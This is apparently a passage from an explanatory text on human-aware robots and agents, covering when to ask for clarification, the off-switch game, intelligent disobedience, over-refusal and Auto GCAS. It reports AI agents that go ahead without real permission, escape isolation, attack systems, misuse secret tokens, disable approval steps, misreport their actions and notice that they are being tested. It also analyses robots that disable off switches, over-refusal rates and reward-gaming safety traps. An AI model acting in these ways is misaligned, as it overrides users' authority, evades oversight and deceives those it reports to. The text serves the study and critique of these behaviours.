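Suppose the handler says "left", the robot infers from this with a probability of 0.89 that she wants the pharmacy, and interrupting her to ask counts as a loss of 2. If a mistake would count as a loss of 10, the expected loss from carrying on is 0.11 × 10 = 1.1, so the robot should carry on. If a mistake would count as a loss of 30, perhaps because the pharmacy is about to close, the expected loss is 3.3 and the robot should ask. Its belief about where she is going is the same in both cases, so a robot that always asked below a fixed level of confidence would ask too often when a mistake would be minor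 or too rarely when it would be serious.

This calculation assumes that the robot gets a correct answer. On a noisy street it might mishear one answer in 20. Asking would then reduce the chance of a mistake from 11% to 5%, which saves 0.06 × 30 = 1.8. That is less than the interruption costs, so the robot should carry on or wait for a quieter spot.

It also assumes that the robot has to ask now or not at all. If the pharmacy and the café lie in the same direction for the first three streets, a wrong guess makes no difference until the routes part, and the handler may have mentioned her errand by then. But the robot shouldn't wait to ask until they are halfway across a road, when she needs to listen to the traffic.

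### The off-switch game

Similar reasoning applies to whether a machine should let a person stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that is thinking of taking some action. The set-up is a simple assistance game, in which the person and the robot both gain *U* from the action but only the person knows *U*. The robot moves first, and can do one of the following:

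- act at once, bypassing her (for example by disabling its off switch), which is worth *U*
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- defer, by announcing the action and waiting for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is a new shortcut, worth +6 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Taking it at once is worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 10 = 1.2 on average. If the robot defers to someone who judges correctly, she will allow the shortcut when it is good and stop the robot when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.2. The difference of 3 is the expected loss from a bad shortcut, 0.3 × 10, which deferring avoids. Deferring is a way of asking, and it is valuable for the same reason.

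Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the person chooses rationally, the robot never does worse by deferring, and it does better if it thinks the action could be good or bad for her. If she presses the switch, that is evidence that the action would have been bad for her, so the robot doesn't need a separate rule telling it to obey.

The switch provides this evidence only if her choice depends on *U*. If lightning hit the switch half the time, deferring would be worth half of 1.2, and the robot would do better to act at once.

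People are more reliable than lightning, but they make mistakes. If the person errs with probability *e*, deferring is worth

0.7 × 6 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 10 × *e* = 4.2 − 7.2*e*.

This falls below 1.2 once *e* exceeds about 0.42. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the child an off switch. Their own model of error is more realistic than a constant *e* because people in it make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

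A confident robot tolerates much less error. If it were 99% sure that the shortcut was good, it would bypass anyone who erred more than about 1.7% of the time. If it were completely sure, it would bypass anyone who might err at all. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first communicates her preferences and the robot estimates *U* from what she communicates. In this version too, when she isn't fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

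Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that such a robot would defer so readily it would be too inefficient to be useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Making it defer more than that reduced its value, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

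### How far to trust the result

In the game, deferring carries no penalty. If stopping to consult the handler carries a penalty of 2, as a question does, deferring about the shortcut is worthwhile only if she errs less than about 14% of the time. A robot that consulted her about everything would also exhaust her.

The robot also has to estimate how often she errs. If she is wrong 10% of the time but the robot thinks she is wrong 50% of the time, it will take the shortcut without consulting her, which is worth 1.2, when deferring would have been worth 3.48. A misspecified model of the person can therefore remove the robot's reason to listen to her, and so can a false belief about the action. A robot that gives no probability to the shortcut being dangerous has nothing to learn from the switch, even if the shortcut is dangerous.

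Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation in that the robot can learn about *U* only from the person's choice. If it had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. More generally, the robot has less incentive to defer as it becomes more certain of what she wants, whether or not its belief is correct.

All of this also assumes that the robot is trying to do what is best for her, and getting it to do so is the hard part of building one. The game gives designers a good reason to represent uncertainty honestly, but they would be unwise to rely on it as the only safeguard when they could also fit a stop button that the robot's software cannot disable.

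### Why a change of plan calls for notice

The robot doesn't always need to ask. If it finds the pavement closed and knows another route that is just as good, a question would waste the handler's time, but the robot should still tell her that it is changing course.

Cohen and Levesque's theory of joint intentions, which extends their logic of individual commitment to teams, explains why. Someone pursuing a goal alone can drop it without telling anyone, but a team member who discovers a reason to drop a shared goal takes on a new goal of making sure that everyone knows the reason and knows that the others know it.

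The members need to tell each other about changes because they rely on each other's commitments. The handler may be counting side streets to know when they reach the pharmacy. If the robot takes a parallel road without telling her, her count becomes useless without her knowing. If it reliably announces changes, she can take its silence to mean that the plan still holds, and she doesn't have to keep checking.

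The theory also suggests what the robot doesn't need to announce. If the two have settled on a destination and a route, the robot should announce a change to either. They never agreed which side of each lamp post to pass, so it can decide that by itself. Some changes, though, are her decision. If the pharmacy turns out to be shut, the robot should ask her where to go next rather than just announce that it is taking her to the café.

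### A robot that took the initiative

In *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, Schermerhorn and Scheutz (2009) tested how people respond to a robot that acts on its own judgement and tells them so. Ten students each led a simulated robot on an imaginary planet. The student searched a room for boxes and solved the multiplication problems inside them to represent measuring rocks. The robot had to find a place with a strong enough signal and send the results to a spacecraft within four minutes.

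In one version, the robot only followed commands. In the other, it ranked its goals by multiplying each goal's importance by its urgency, which rose as the deadline approached. After 150 seconds it would start looking for a signal without waiting for an order, and after 195 seconds it would start transmitting. It announced these changes and explained why whenever it didn't follow a command.

Students did three runs with each robot. They got their data out an average of 2.6 times with the robot that took the initiative and 0.8 times with the other. On a nine-point scale, they rated the robot that took the initiative more helpful (7.3 against 3.4) and more like a member of the team (7.0 against 3.5). Nine of the ten students gave it commands that it declined to carry out, but the students rated the two robots about equally disobedient (4.6 and 4.7).

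These differences are large for such a small study, but the conditions favored the robot that took the initiative. It took over only when time was short, and its actions served the mission. Schermerhorn and Scheutz planned a further experiment with a robot whose initiative harmed the team, which people would presumably like less. Only the robot that took the initiative announced its changes of plan, so the study can't show how much the announcements contributed. The published p-values match one-sided tests, and the usual two-sided tests would roughly double them.

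### What interruptions cost

The same experiment gives a rough idea of how much attention it takes to direct a robot. Students issued an average of 79.9 commands to the robot that only followed orders and 54.4 to the more independent one. They completed an average of 6.4 multiplication problems with each robot, but got 4.5 right with the independent robot and 3.5 with the one that only followed orders. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), so it is only weak evidence that giving orders distracted them. A robot's questions might be more disruptive than the students' commands, because the students could choose when to speak.

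Mirsky notes that people may find a robot's questions intrusive or distracting, particularly if it asks often or at a bad moment, so the cost *c* is unlikely to stay the same throughout a walk. Suppose *c* is 2 for the first question and rises by 0.2 with each later one. If every question would prevent an expected loss of 3.3, the first seven are worth asking but the eighth, with *c* at 3.4, is not. The robot should save its questions for the decisions with the most at stake, and could ask several at once before the walk.

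If the person can't be reached, the robot has to weigh the consequences of a wrong guess against those of waiting. Mirsky describes Electric Elves, an office system that would reschedule a meeting without approval when its user was unavailable. This seems reasonable for meetings, since people can usually undo the change.

### Whether current agents ask

OpenAI describes something close to the rule for asking in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026. The model uses context to fill routine gaps, and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it can ask a question and keep doing work that doesn't depend on the answer, so asking delays the work less. If the user doesn't reply, the model makes assumptions where they seem sensible and holds off on consequential decisions.

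That is a company's account of its own product, so tests are better evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several, including one in which models did office work such as handling email and sales in simulated workplaces. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI tested the models with and without a written policy on when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before making a purchase.

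| Bad outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

For the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths. A fixed rule can apparently make up for a lot of poor judgement, at least for purchases, where it is easy to say in advance what needs approval. The policy did little for Astra, which caused far fewer bad outcomes even without it. These figures cover only harm, so a model that asked before every click would score very well. OpenAI also designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so ordinary use should produce fewer.

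Asking is useful only if the agent waits for a real answer. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which it appeared to have internet access by accident, though everything outside the exercise was simulated. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its written reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. An automated reply doesn't depend on whether the action is a good idea, so it gives the agent no information about whether to go ahead.

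### How often agents exceed their authority

In the same exercises, Astra sometimes attacked targets on the simulated internet, for instance by offering malicious code to an open-source project. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the runs may not show what it would do to real targets.

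OpenAI found a similar pattern in GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, which were both more likely to work around an implied refusal than an explicit one. When a second model had blocked an action and told them not to try anything similar, Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs and Astra never did. When the barrier was something like an "access denied" error, Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes. OpenAI says that when its coding agents misbehave, it is generally because they are overeager and assume that anything not unambiguously prohibited is allowed.

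To estimate how often this happens in real work, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff and had each model redo the final step with simulated tools. A monitoring model looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, and flagged 34 of Astra's attempts, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one of Astra's flagged attempts, the user had asked it to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret access token from the service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. In another, Astra had to set up an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. It gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off the approval step.

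One in 1,600 is a low rate, but an agent that did a million such tasks a day would overstep about 600 times a day. The estimate depends on the monitoring model's judgement, and in 9.6% of runs Astra showed signs of recognising that it was being tested.

Examples like the Slack token show that the rule for asking is incomplete. Suppose Astra was 99% sure that the user wouldn't mind, and that the loss from being wrong would be 100. The expected loss from going ahead is 1, so if the loss from asking is 2, under the rule it should go ahead. But the user hadn't given it permission to use the token, and a good guess about what someone would allow is not permission. An agent therefore needs to know which decisions belong to the user, and to ask about those even when it is fairly sure of the answer.

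### Incidents and a cancelled release

Agents have also exceeded their authority outside simulations. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal security tests, run with reduced safeguards, in which the company's models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also disclosed cases in which its agents accessed US and Australian government websites in ways it hadn't intended.

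In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was also more likely to push ahead without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe, and it was less honest about what it had or hadn't done.

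Newer models have not consistently been better at staying within bounds. The security company NeuralTrust reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.5 because it was more persistent. Persistence helps a model finish more tasks, but it can also lead the model to work around obstacles that are meant to stop it. GPT-6 Astra then did better than Sol, but GPT-6.1 Astra did worse again.

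GPT-6.1 Astra's two faults are worse together, because a user whose agent doesn't ask beforehand relies on its report to learn what it did. If a guide robot took its handler through a building site without asking and then told her they had followed the usual road, she would have no reason to object, and she might let it choose the route again the next day.

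## Declining a human command

Suppose a handler at the kerb says "forward" to her guide robot as a car runs the red light. The robot has no time to ask her about the command, and obeying it could kill her, so the robot has to decline.

### Inability, refusal, protest and rebellion

A robot that doesn't do as its user says may be unable to, for example because its battery is flat. It refuses if it could carry out the command but doesn't. It protests if it objects but complies when the person insists. It rebels if it rejects the goal because the goal conflicts with its own aims.

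In the position paper *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier definition of a "rebel agent" as one that may refuse whatever conflicts with "its own motivation". They prefer "non-compliance", because a robot can have good reasons to refuse that have nothing to do with its own motivation. A guide robot that refuses to leave the kerb, for example, does so for its handler's sake.

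Some people object that a robot can't really disobey if its developers programmed it to refuse. Mirsky replies that the robot disobeys its user, not its developers. The user didn't write the program, so from her perspective the robot is really refusing her command.

### Five tests for accepting a command

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five questions that a robot should consider before it accepts a command:

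1. *Knowledge.* Does it know how to do this?
2. *Capacity.* Is it physically able to?
3. *Goal priority and timing.* Can it do this right now?
4. *Social role and obligation.* Does its role oblige it to do this for this person?
5. *Normative permissibility.* Would doing this violate any norm?

The questions about knowledge, capacity and timing mostly test whether a system can carry out a command, while those about role and norms give grounds for refusing it. In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) describe how a robot that doesn't consider role and norms might follow any stranger who told it to, or fetch a builder "one more plank" by tearing it off the neighbour's fence.

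In Briggs and Scheutz's system, the robot adopts a goal φ by this rule:

obliged to do φ, and not permitted to leave φ undone ⇒ adopt φ.

A robot is normally obliged to do what its supervisor wants, but it may decline an action that could harm anyone, including itself. Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated this with a small humanoid robot standing at the edge of a surface. When a person told it to walk forward, it refused because its sonar detected no surface ahead, and it refused again when the person repeated the command. It walked after the person promised to catch it, because the system treated the promise as an exception to the safety rule.

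The rule needs adjusting for a guide robot. Any crossing could harm someone, so a robot that refused whenever harm was possible would never cross a road. Designers would have to set a level of risk above which it should refuse. The robot should also be careful about which assurances it accepts. The person in the demonstration could see the robot and catch it, but a blind handler who says "it's clear" may only be repeating the mistake that led to the refusal.

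These tests require very little information about the person. The system represents what she wants the robot to do and what authority she has over it, but not her reasons or her beliefs about the road.

### Five steps at the crossing

Mirsky and Stone's five steps require much more:

| Step | At the crossing | Model of the handler it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Global objectives | Keep her safe | Her wish not to be hit, which designers can build in |
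| Local objectives | Get her to the pharmacy | Her current goal |
| Plan recognition | She means to use this crossing now | Her plan, and her belief that the road is clear |
| Consistency check | Walking forward now would put her in danger | The plan from the previous step |
| Mediation | Wait, or lead her to another crossing | Her goal, and how she will react to the robot's action |

"Hop up" is the usual command for urging on a guide dog that has stalled. Mirsky and Stone want the robot to ignore this command too if a car is coming. It may also have to hold the handler back physically, with a force that depends on the situation. Correcting a drift towards the edge of the pavement takes less force than stopping her in front of a car, and a sudden pull could make her fall.

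They don't count every safety restriction as intelligent disobedience. A wheelchair that won't drive into a wall doesn't qualify, because it doesn't reason about its user's goal. By that standard, neither does a robot that stays at the kerb just because it detects a car. It would protect its handler as well as a robot that reasons about the handler's goal, because the conflict is obvious from the command and the car alone.

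Her goal and plan become important when the robot must offer an alternative or when the danger is further along the route. Knowing them may also let the robot explain the problem before she gives the command, so that it doesn't have to refuse. Mirsky and Stone sensibly propose measuring how often a robot resolves conflicts this way and how quickly it notices them.

### How far disobedience should go

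Mirsky relates disobedience to how much autonomy a system has:

| Level of autonomy | Example of disobedience |
|---|---|
| L0: none | A factory arm stops because of a faulty motor, which only looks like disobedience |
| L1: supports a person | A grammar checker corrects a serious error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction |
| L2: handles defined sub-tasks | A robot vacuum won't continue when a small animal is in its path |
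| L3: autonomous in some conditions | A surgical robot pauses a surgeon's stitching when it detects unexpected bleeding |
| L4: autonomous within constraints | A warehouse robot enters a restricted zone in an emergency |
| L5: fully autonomous | A system that runs a farm switches to a type of plant outside its original mission |

A guide dog that refuses to step into the road is at L2, and one that pulls its handler around an obstacle is at L3. At L5 there are no commands to disobey, so disobedience means rejecting the mission itself, which is rebellion in the sense above.

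The scale is useful for describing systems, but it isn't a list of things they ought to do. It seems plainly wrong for the grammar checker to change a lawyer's document after the lawyer has said no. The example also contradicts Mirsky's own description of L1, in which the user decides about corrections.

Mirsky also proposes three limits. Researchers should start with settings in which the machine and the people share a mission and have fully aligned objectives. They should clearly define where the machine may act on its own. Human designers should keep ultimate control, including over the thresholds at which the machine intervenes. That control matters because, as in the L4 example, a robot that may break its constraints in an emergency also decides what counts as an emergency. Mirsky warns that people could exploit a system's ability to disobey by getting it to override its own safeguards.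 For example, someone might get the warehouse robot through the fence by convincing it that there was a fire.

### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models refusal as a game between a leader, such as a blind handler, and a follower, such as a guide robot. On each turn the leader proposes an action and the follower obeys or disobeys. If the follower disobeys, both stay where they are. The game ends when the leader reaches the goal or comes to harm.

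Each action either reaches the goal at once, harms the leader, or does neither. The follower can tell which kind it is. The leader can recognise only the actions that reach the goal, so a harmful step and a harmless step along the way look the same to her. The payoffs are:

| What happens | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| The leader reaches the goal | +1 | 0 |
| The follower obeys a harmful command | −1 | −1 |
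| The follower blocks a harmful command | 0 | +1 |
| The follower blocks a harmless command | 0 | −1 |

If the game lasts one turn, the follower should block harmful commands and obey all others. Over many turns, it may do better by keeping the leader in a *safety trap*, Hornig and Mirsky's term for a set of places where no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another place in the set. If the follower blocks every harmful command there, the leader stays safe but never reaches the goal.

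Suppose the only way out of a housing estate is across a motorway. The handler wanders around inside, and half her commands would take her onto the motorway. The robot earns a point each time it blocks one of these, so after 100 commands it has about 50 points. It would have earned nothing if she had reached the pharmacy. Before she enters the estate, the robot could refuse a safe turn towards the pharmacy so that she might try the estate instead. It would lose one point for the refusal and regain it after about two commands in the estate.

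The robot has this incentive because it gains a point for every harm it blocks. If designers changed that payoff to zero and kept the penalties, it would still do best to block harmful commands and obey harmless ones. But it would score zero both in the estate and at the pharmacy, so it would gain nothing by keeping her in the trap. To give it a reason to steer her away from the estate, the designers would also have to reward it for reaching her goal.

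Hornig and Mirsky argue that the leader can escape the problem by persisting. The follower loses a point each time it refuses a harmless command, so under optimal play it gives way, and the leader reaches the goal if a safe path exists. In the game, an action that reaches the goal is never harmful, so the leader can safely persist with it. But a real pharmacy can be across a road with a car coming, and a handler who responds to refusals by insisting will defeat the purpose of a robot that refuses.

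According to the paper, the follower also doesn't need a reward for reaching the goal, or even to know what the goal is. The paper's formal definition lets the follower recognise actions that reach the goal, but in a single turn its best strategy is to treat them like any other harmless action. This is good evidence against the claim that a machine must model someone's intent to refuse a command.

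However, the follower in the game can only say yes or no. To suggest another crossing, it would need to know where the handler was going. And some commands are harmful only because of what the person wants or believes. Deleting a folder is fine if the user is clearing out old drafts, but disastrous if it holds the only copy of her thesis and she thinks she has a backup.

### What perfect obedience costs

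Refusing can also help when the command is merely a poor choice. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, calculate what a robot gives up by always obeying. In their model, a person gives orders that usually, but not always, serve her preferences. The robot learns those preferences from her orders. Its *autonomy advantage* is

Δ = E[reward from the robot's choice − reward from following the order].

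Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of the person, acting on its best estimate of her preferences, serves them at least as well, on average, as a robot that always obeys her. Always obeying is optimal only if she never makes a mistake.

Suppose the handler orders the better of two routes on 80% of trips, and the worse one takes five minutes longer. An obedient robot wastes an average of one minute per trip. A robot that has learned exactly what she wants wastes none, but it disobeys her on 20% of trips. If she makes more mistakes, the robot can eventually save more time by disobeying, but it also learns more slowly because her orders are less reliable evidence of what she wants.

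A robot's model may leave out something its user cares about. Suppose it considers only walking time, and the user orders a six-minute route to avoid drilling on the four-minute one. The robot will treat her order as a mistake and take her past the drilling every day. In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but still did better than if they had always obeyed. Designers should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

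A robot can sometimes detect that its model of a person's preferences leaves something out. Suppose there are walking routes of four, six and nine minutes. Someone who cares only about time will choose the four-minute route if she dislikes walking and the nine-minute route if she enjoys it. If she orders the six-minute route, something else must matter to her. Milli and colleagues' robot obeys the first ten orders while checking whether each one fits its model. If too many don't, it keeps obeying. In simulations, this check improved results when the model was missing relevant features and did no harm when it wasn't.

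The check relies on the robot estimating the person's preferences as those that make her orders most probable. Such a robot will follow her first order if any preferences could explain it. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it also makes the same choices regardless of how often it assumes she errs.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience. This is good advice for choosing routes, where a mistake wastes a few minutes, but terrible advice at a kerb, where one of the first commands a robot obeys without question might be fatal. Designers could reasonably require robots to obey commands about where to go, but allow them to refuse a step that would put someone in front of a car.

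### Who has the last word

If a robot can refuse, its designers also have to decide whether the user can overrule it. Slavkovik and colleagues discuss ten cases and give a table of which kinds of refusal a user may override. Applied to the cases, the table gives roughly these answers:

| Refusal | Ground | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|---|
| A guide robot won't cross in front of a car | Unsafe for the user | Yes |
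| A nurse robot won't fetch water while another patient shows signs of cardiac arrest | Unsafe for others | No |
| An assistant won't make a sandwich because its battery is empty | Not feasible | No |
| An assistant won't make a sandwich because there is no food | Not feasible | No |
| A taxi won't make an illegal U-turn to get to hospital sooner | Illegal | Yes |
| A taxi won't drive off-road because this would damage it | Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
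| A taxi won't make an illegal U-turn on an empty street | Illegal | Yes |
| An assistant won't send phishing emails | Unethical | Yes |
| An assistant won't bring an alcoholic a beer | Bad for the user | Yes |
| A cleaning robot won't clean a spill assigned to another robot | Inefficient | In an emergency |

The robot must always justify its refusal. To overrule it, the user must show that they have the authority and must accept liability for what happens. If the refusal is about law or ethics, the user must also argue the point with the robot.

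Slavkovik and colleagues seem wrong to let a user who accepts liability overrule a refusal to help with phishing. They don't let users overrule a refusal that protects bystanders, because bystanders can't consent to the risk. But the people who would receive the phishing emails haven't consented either, and the user's acceptance of liability won't return their money. The rules AI companies set for their models include some refusals that no user can overrule.

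The guide-robot case is harder, and the paper is inconsistent about it. According to the table, users can overrule refusals made for their own safety. The text's example is a surgeon who decides that a risky approach is necessary even though a medical robot refuses. But an earlier passage lists the guide robot among the cases where obeying would cause serious direct harm and the person should have no choice.

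One way to reconcile these passages is to ask what the person knows. The surgeon understands the risk and has decided to take it, or at least to let the patient take it. The handler who says "forward" believes there is no car, so she hasn't accepted the risk of being hit, even if she repeats the command. The Israel Guide Dog Center quotes a handler, Eitan, who heard the beep of a pedestrian light and told his dog Luna to go forward. She didn't move, and when he tried again she backed up. Moments later a motorcycle ran the red light. Eitan's second command was an attempt to overrule Luna, but he still didn't know about the motorcycle.

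A guide robot should therefore tell the handler why it has stopped, and treat only a command given after that as an override. If the danger is a car two seconds away, the car will have passed before she has heard the explanation. If the danger is lasting but moderate, such as an icy pavement, she can weigh the risk as a sighted pedestrian would, and the robot should normally let her decide. Crossing in front of a car also endangers other people, since the driver may swerve, so the robot shouldn't always obey even an informed handler.

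### How people respond to refusals

Eitan wasn't unusual in repeating himself. In experiments that Briggs and colleagues review, people told a small humanoid robot to knock over towers of coloured cans, including a red one they had just seen it finish building. When they told it to knock down the red tower, the robot protested, and if they kept insisting it began to show distress. It complied after three repeated requests.

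When the robot protested, nearly everyone who hadn't left the red tower until last sent it to a different tower. Between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot ran out of protests. The results were similar with a robot that didn't look human, and with written protests instead of spoken ones.

These protests were fairly effective, given that only some cans were at stake. But at least half of the participants apparently persisted until the robot complied, so a guide robot that complied after the third "forward" command would probably step into the road often.

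Wording can also matter. Briggs and colleagues cite evidence that when someone gives an unacceptable command, a robot that asks for clarification may have a bad influence on that person and on bystanders. If the handler told her robot to push someone out of the way and it asked "the man in the red coat?", the question would imply that pushing people was acceptable. This evidence is preliminary, but it suggests a robot should ask questions when it is unsure what someone wants, not when it has already decided to refuse.

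People generally approve of refusals when a command is clearly dangerous. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, asked 54 people, mostly young adults in Ukraine, to read ten scenarios involving risky commands. In one, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate heavier than its rated capacity. Participants' trust in the robot, rated from 1 to 7, averaged 2.84 when it complied, 6.11 when it refused and expressed concern about harm, and 6.20 when it refused and suggested a safer alternative, such as fetching a dolly.

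The gap between complying and refusing is very large, but all ten commands were risky and the descriptions made this clear. The study therefore did not test how people react when a robot refuses a reasonable command. It also didn't include a plain "no", so it can't show how much the concern or the alternative added.

In the paper's simulations, the policy that caused less harm also refused more commands needlessly. When the robot refused every command above a fixed level of estimated risk, 25.8% of the risky commands still led to harm. A policy trained by reinforcement learning cut this to 0.5%, but it refused 19.2 times per episode instead of 10.6, and a smaller share of its refusals were justified (78% instead of 91%). Needless refusals therefore rose from about one per episode to about four. The simulated partner trusted the trained robot far more, but this is weak evidence about real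 people, because the researchers had programmed how trust would respond to refusals and explanations.

Over-refusal is a serious problem when dangerous commands are rare. Suppose ten of a handler's 10,000 commands are dangerous and the robot refuses all ten. If it also refuses 1% of the harmless ones, or about 100, only 9% of its refusals will be justified, and the handler will learn to insist. If it refuses only one harmless command in 10,000, 91% of its refusals will be justified, and the handler will have good reason to stop when it refuses.

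### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on US fighter jets was designed with this problem in mind. It takes control when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article in a US Air Force magazine, describes a student pilot who lost consciousness during a tight turn in an F-16. The jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet while his instructor called on him to recover, then rolled upright and climbed by itself.

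The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot doesn't, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

Its designers set three requirements, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm, for example by exceeding the limits of the aircraft or pilot.
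2. Do not interfere with what the pilot is doing, including deliberate low flying.
3. Prevent collisions.

The system's purpose comes last because, according to an introduction to the system from the FAA VAIL Project, needless interventions could distract or disorient pilots and so make flying more dangerous. If the system can't be sure that there is a real danger, or that it would be helping, it does nothing.

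Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that six earlier warning systems on the F-16 hadn't changed its accident rate per flight hour. The warnings often came too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off, and they couldn't help a pilot who had passed out. In airliners, by contrast, collisions with the ground fell sharply after the introduction of ground proximity alarms, perhaps because airline crews rarely fly close to the ground on purpose.

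In tests that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS performed 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By 2016 it had saved four pilots, and Shapiro reports that the Air Force expected it to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service. It has already passed that figure. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and *Auto GCAS*, a page by its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. These counts assume that the pilots wouldn't have recovered in time by themselves, which seems very likely for the unconscious student but may be less certain in other cases. Aviation Week reported in 2026 that the US Navy would also start fitting the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

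Like the ground proximity alarm, Auto GCAS relies on a constraint that all pilots share and doesn't work out what an individual pilot is trying to do. It intervenes only when pilots have almost no time left to avoid the ground. When it rescues an unconscious pilot, it isn't really refusing a command, because the pilot isn't giving any. But it will also override a conscious pilot who is steering towards the ground without realising it, much as a guide robot overrides a handler who hasn't noticed a car.

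A guide robot's designers should share the concern about needless intervention, but they should not copy the rule of doing nothing when in doubt. Intervening in a jet means a violent manoeuvre that could itself cause harm, whereas intervening at a kerb usually means standing still for a few more seconds. A guide robot that can't tell whether a car is coming should therefore wait.

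## How human-awareness is specified

The designers of Auto GCAS could write its requirements as a short ranked list. It is harder to specify how a guide robot should handle crossings. The robot should stop if the crossing is unsafe, tell its handler why, and still take her where she wants to go. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) warns that what is obviously reasonable to people is very difficult to turn into requirements for a machine. For the guide robot, someone has to decide how close a car must be before a crossing is unsafe, and whether a tug on the harness counts as telling the handler why.

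Designers can specify human-awareness in a planning model, a logical formula, a set of rules with exceptions, a list of dependencies or a page of prose. Lawmakers can also impose parts of the specification. These formats differ in what they can express and what people can check afterwards.

### Planning models that include the person

Montreuil, Clodic and Alami, in *Planning Human Centered Robot Activities*, describe HATP, the Human Aware Task Planner, which plans for a robot and a person together. Designers list the actions each can take and give each action a cost, which can reflect the person's dislike of it as well as its difficulty. They also write social rules, each with a penalty. The score of a plan *P* is

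*S*(*P*) = Σ (costs of its actions) + Σ (penalties for the rules it breaks),

and HATP looks for the plan with the lowest score.

For the crossing, designers could make reaching the pharmacy the task, so that no plan ending elsewhere is valid. They could set a penalty of 1,000 for the handler being in the road when a car is coming, and 5 for stopping without an explanation. If crossing, waiting and speaking each add 1, crossing at once totals 1,001, waiting silently and then crossing totals 7, and waiting, explaining and then crossing totals 3. The robot chooses the plan with the lowest total, so it waits and explains before crossing.

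HATP represents what the person can do and what she dislikes, but not what she believes. It would penalise a silent stop even if she had heard the car herself. Designers could make the penalty depend on whether she knows about the car, but the robot would need some other way to estimate whether she does.

The evidence for HATP is thin. In a simulated example, a man called Bob wanted a drink on his sofa. An ordinary planner without the social penalties had the robot put the bottle on the sofa for Bob to pick up, and gave him parts of several tasks. HATP had Bob fetch the glass while the robot did nearly everything with the bottle. The second plan looks better, but only Montreuil and colleagues judged it, and they had not yet run the planner on a robot.

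A framework that does cover beliefs comes from Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*. It keeps the three models in Kambhampati's earlier address and adds three more:

- the robot's estimate of the person's own model (M<sup>H</sup><sub>r</sub>)
- the robot's view of the whole task, including the person's part in it (M\*<sub>r</sub>)
- the person's view of the whole task, including the robot's part in it (M\*<sub>h</sub>).

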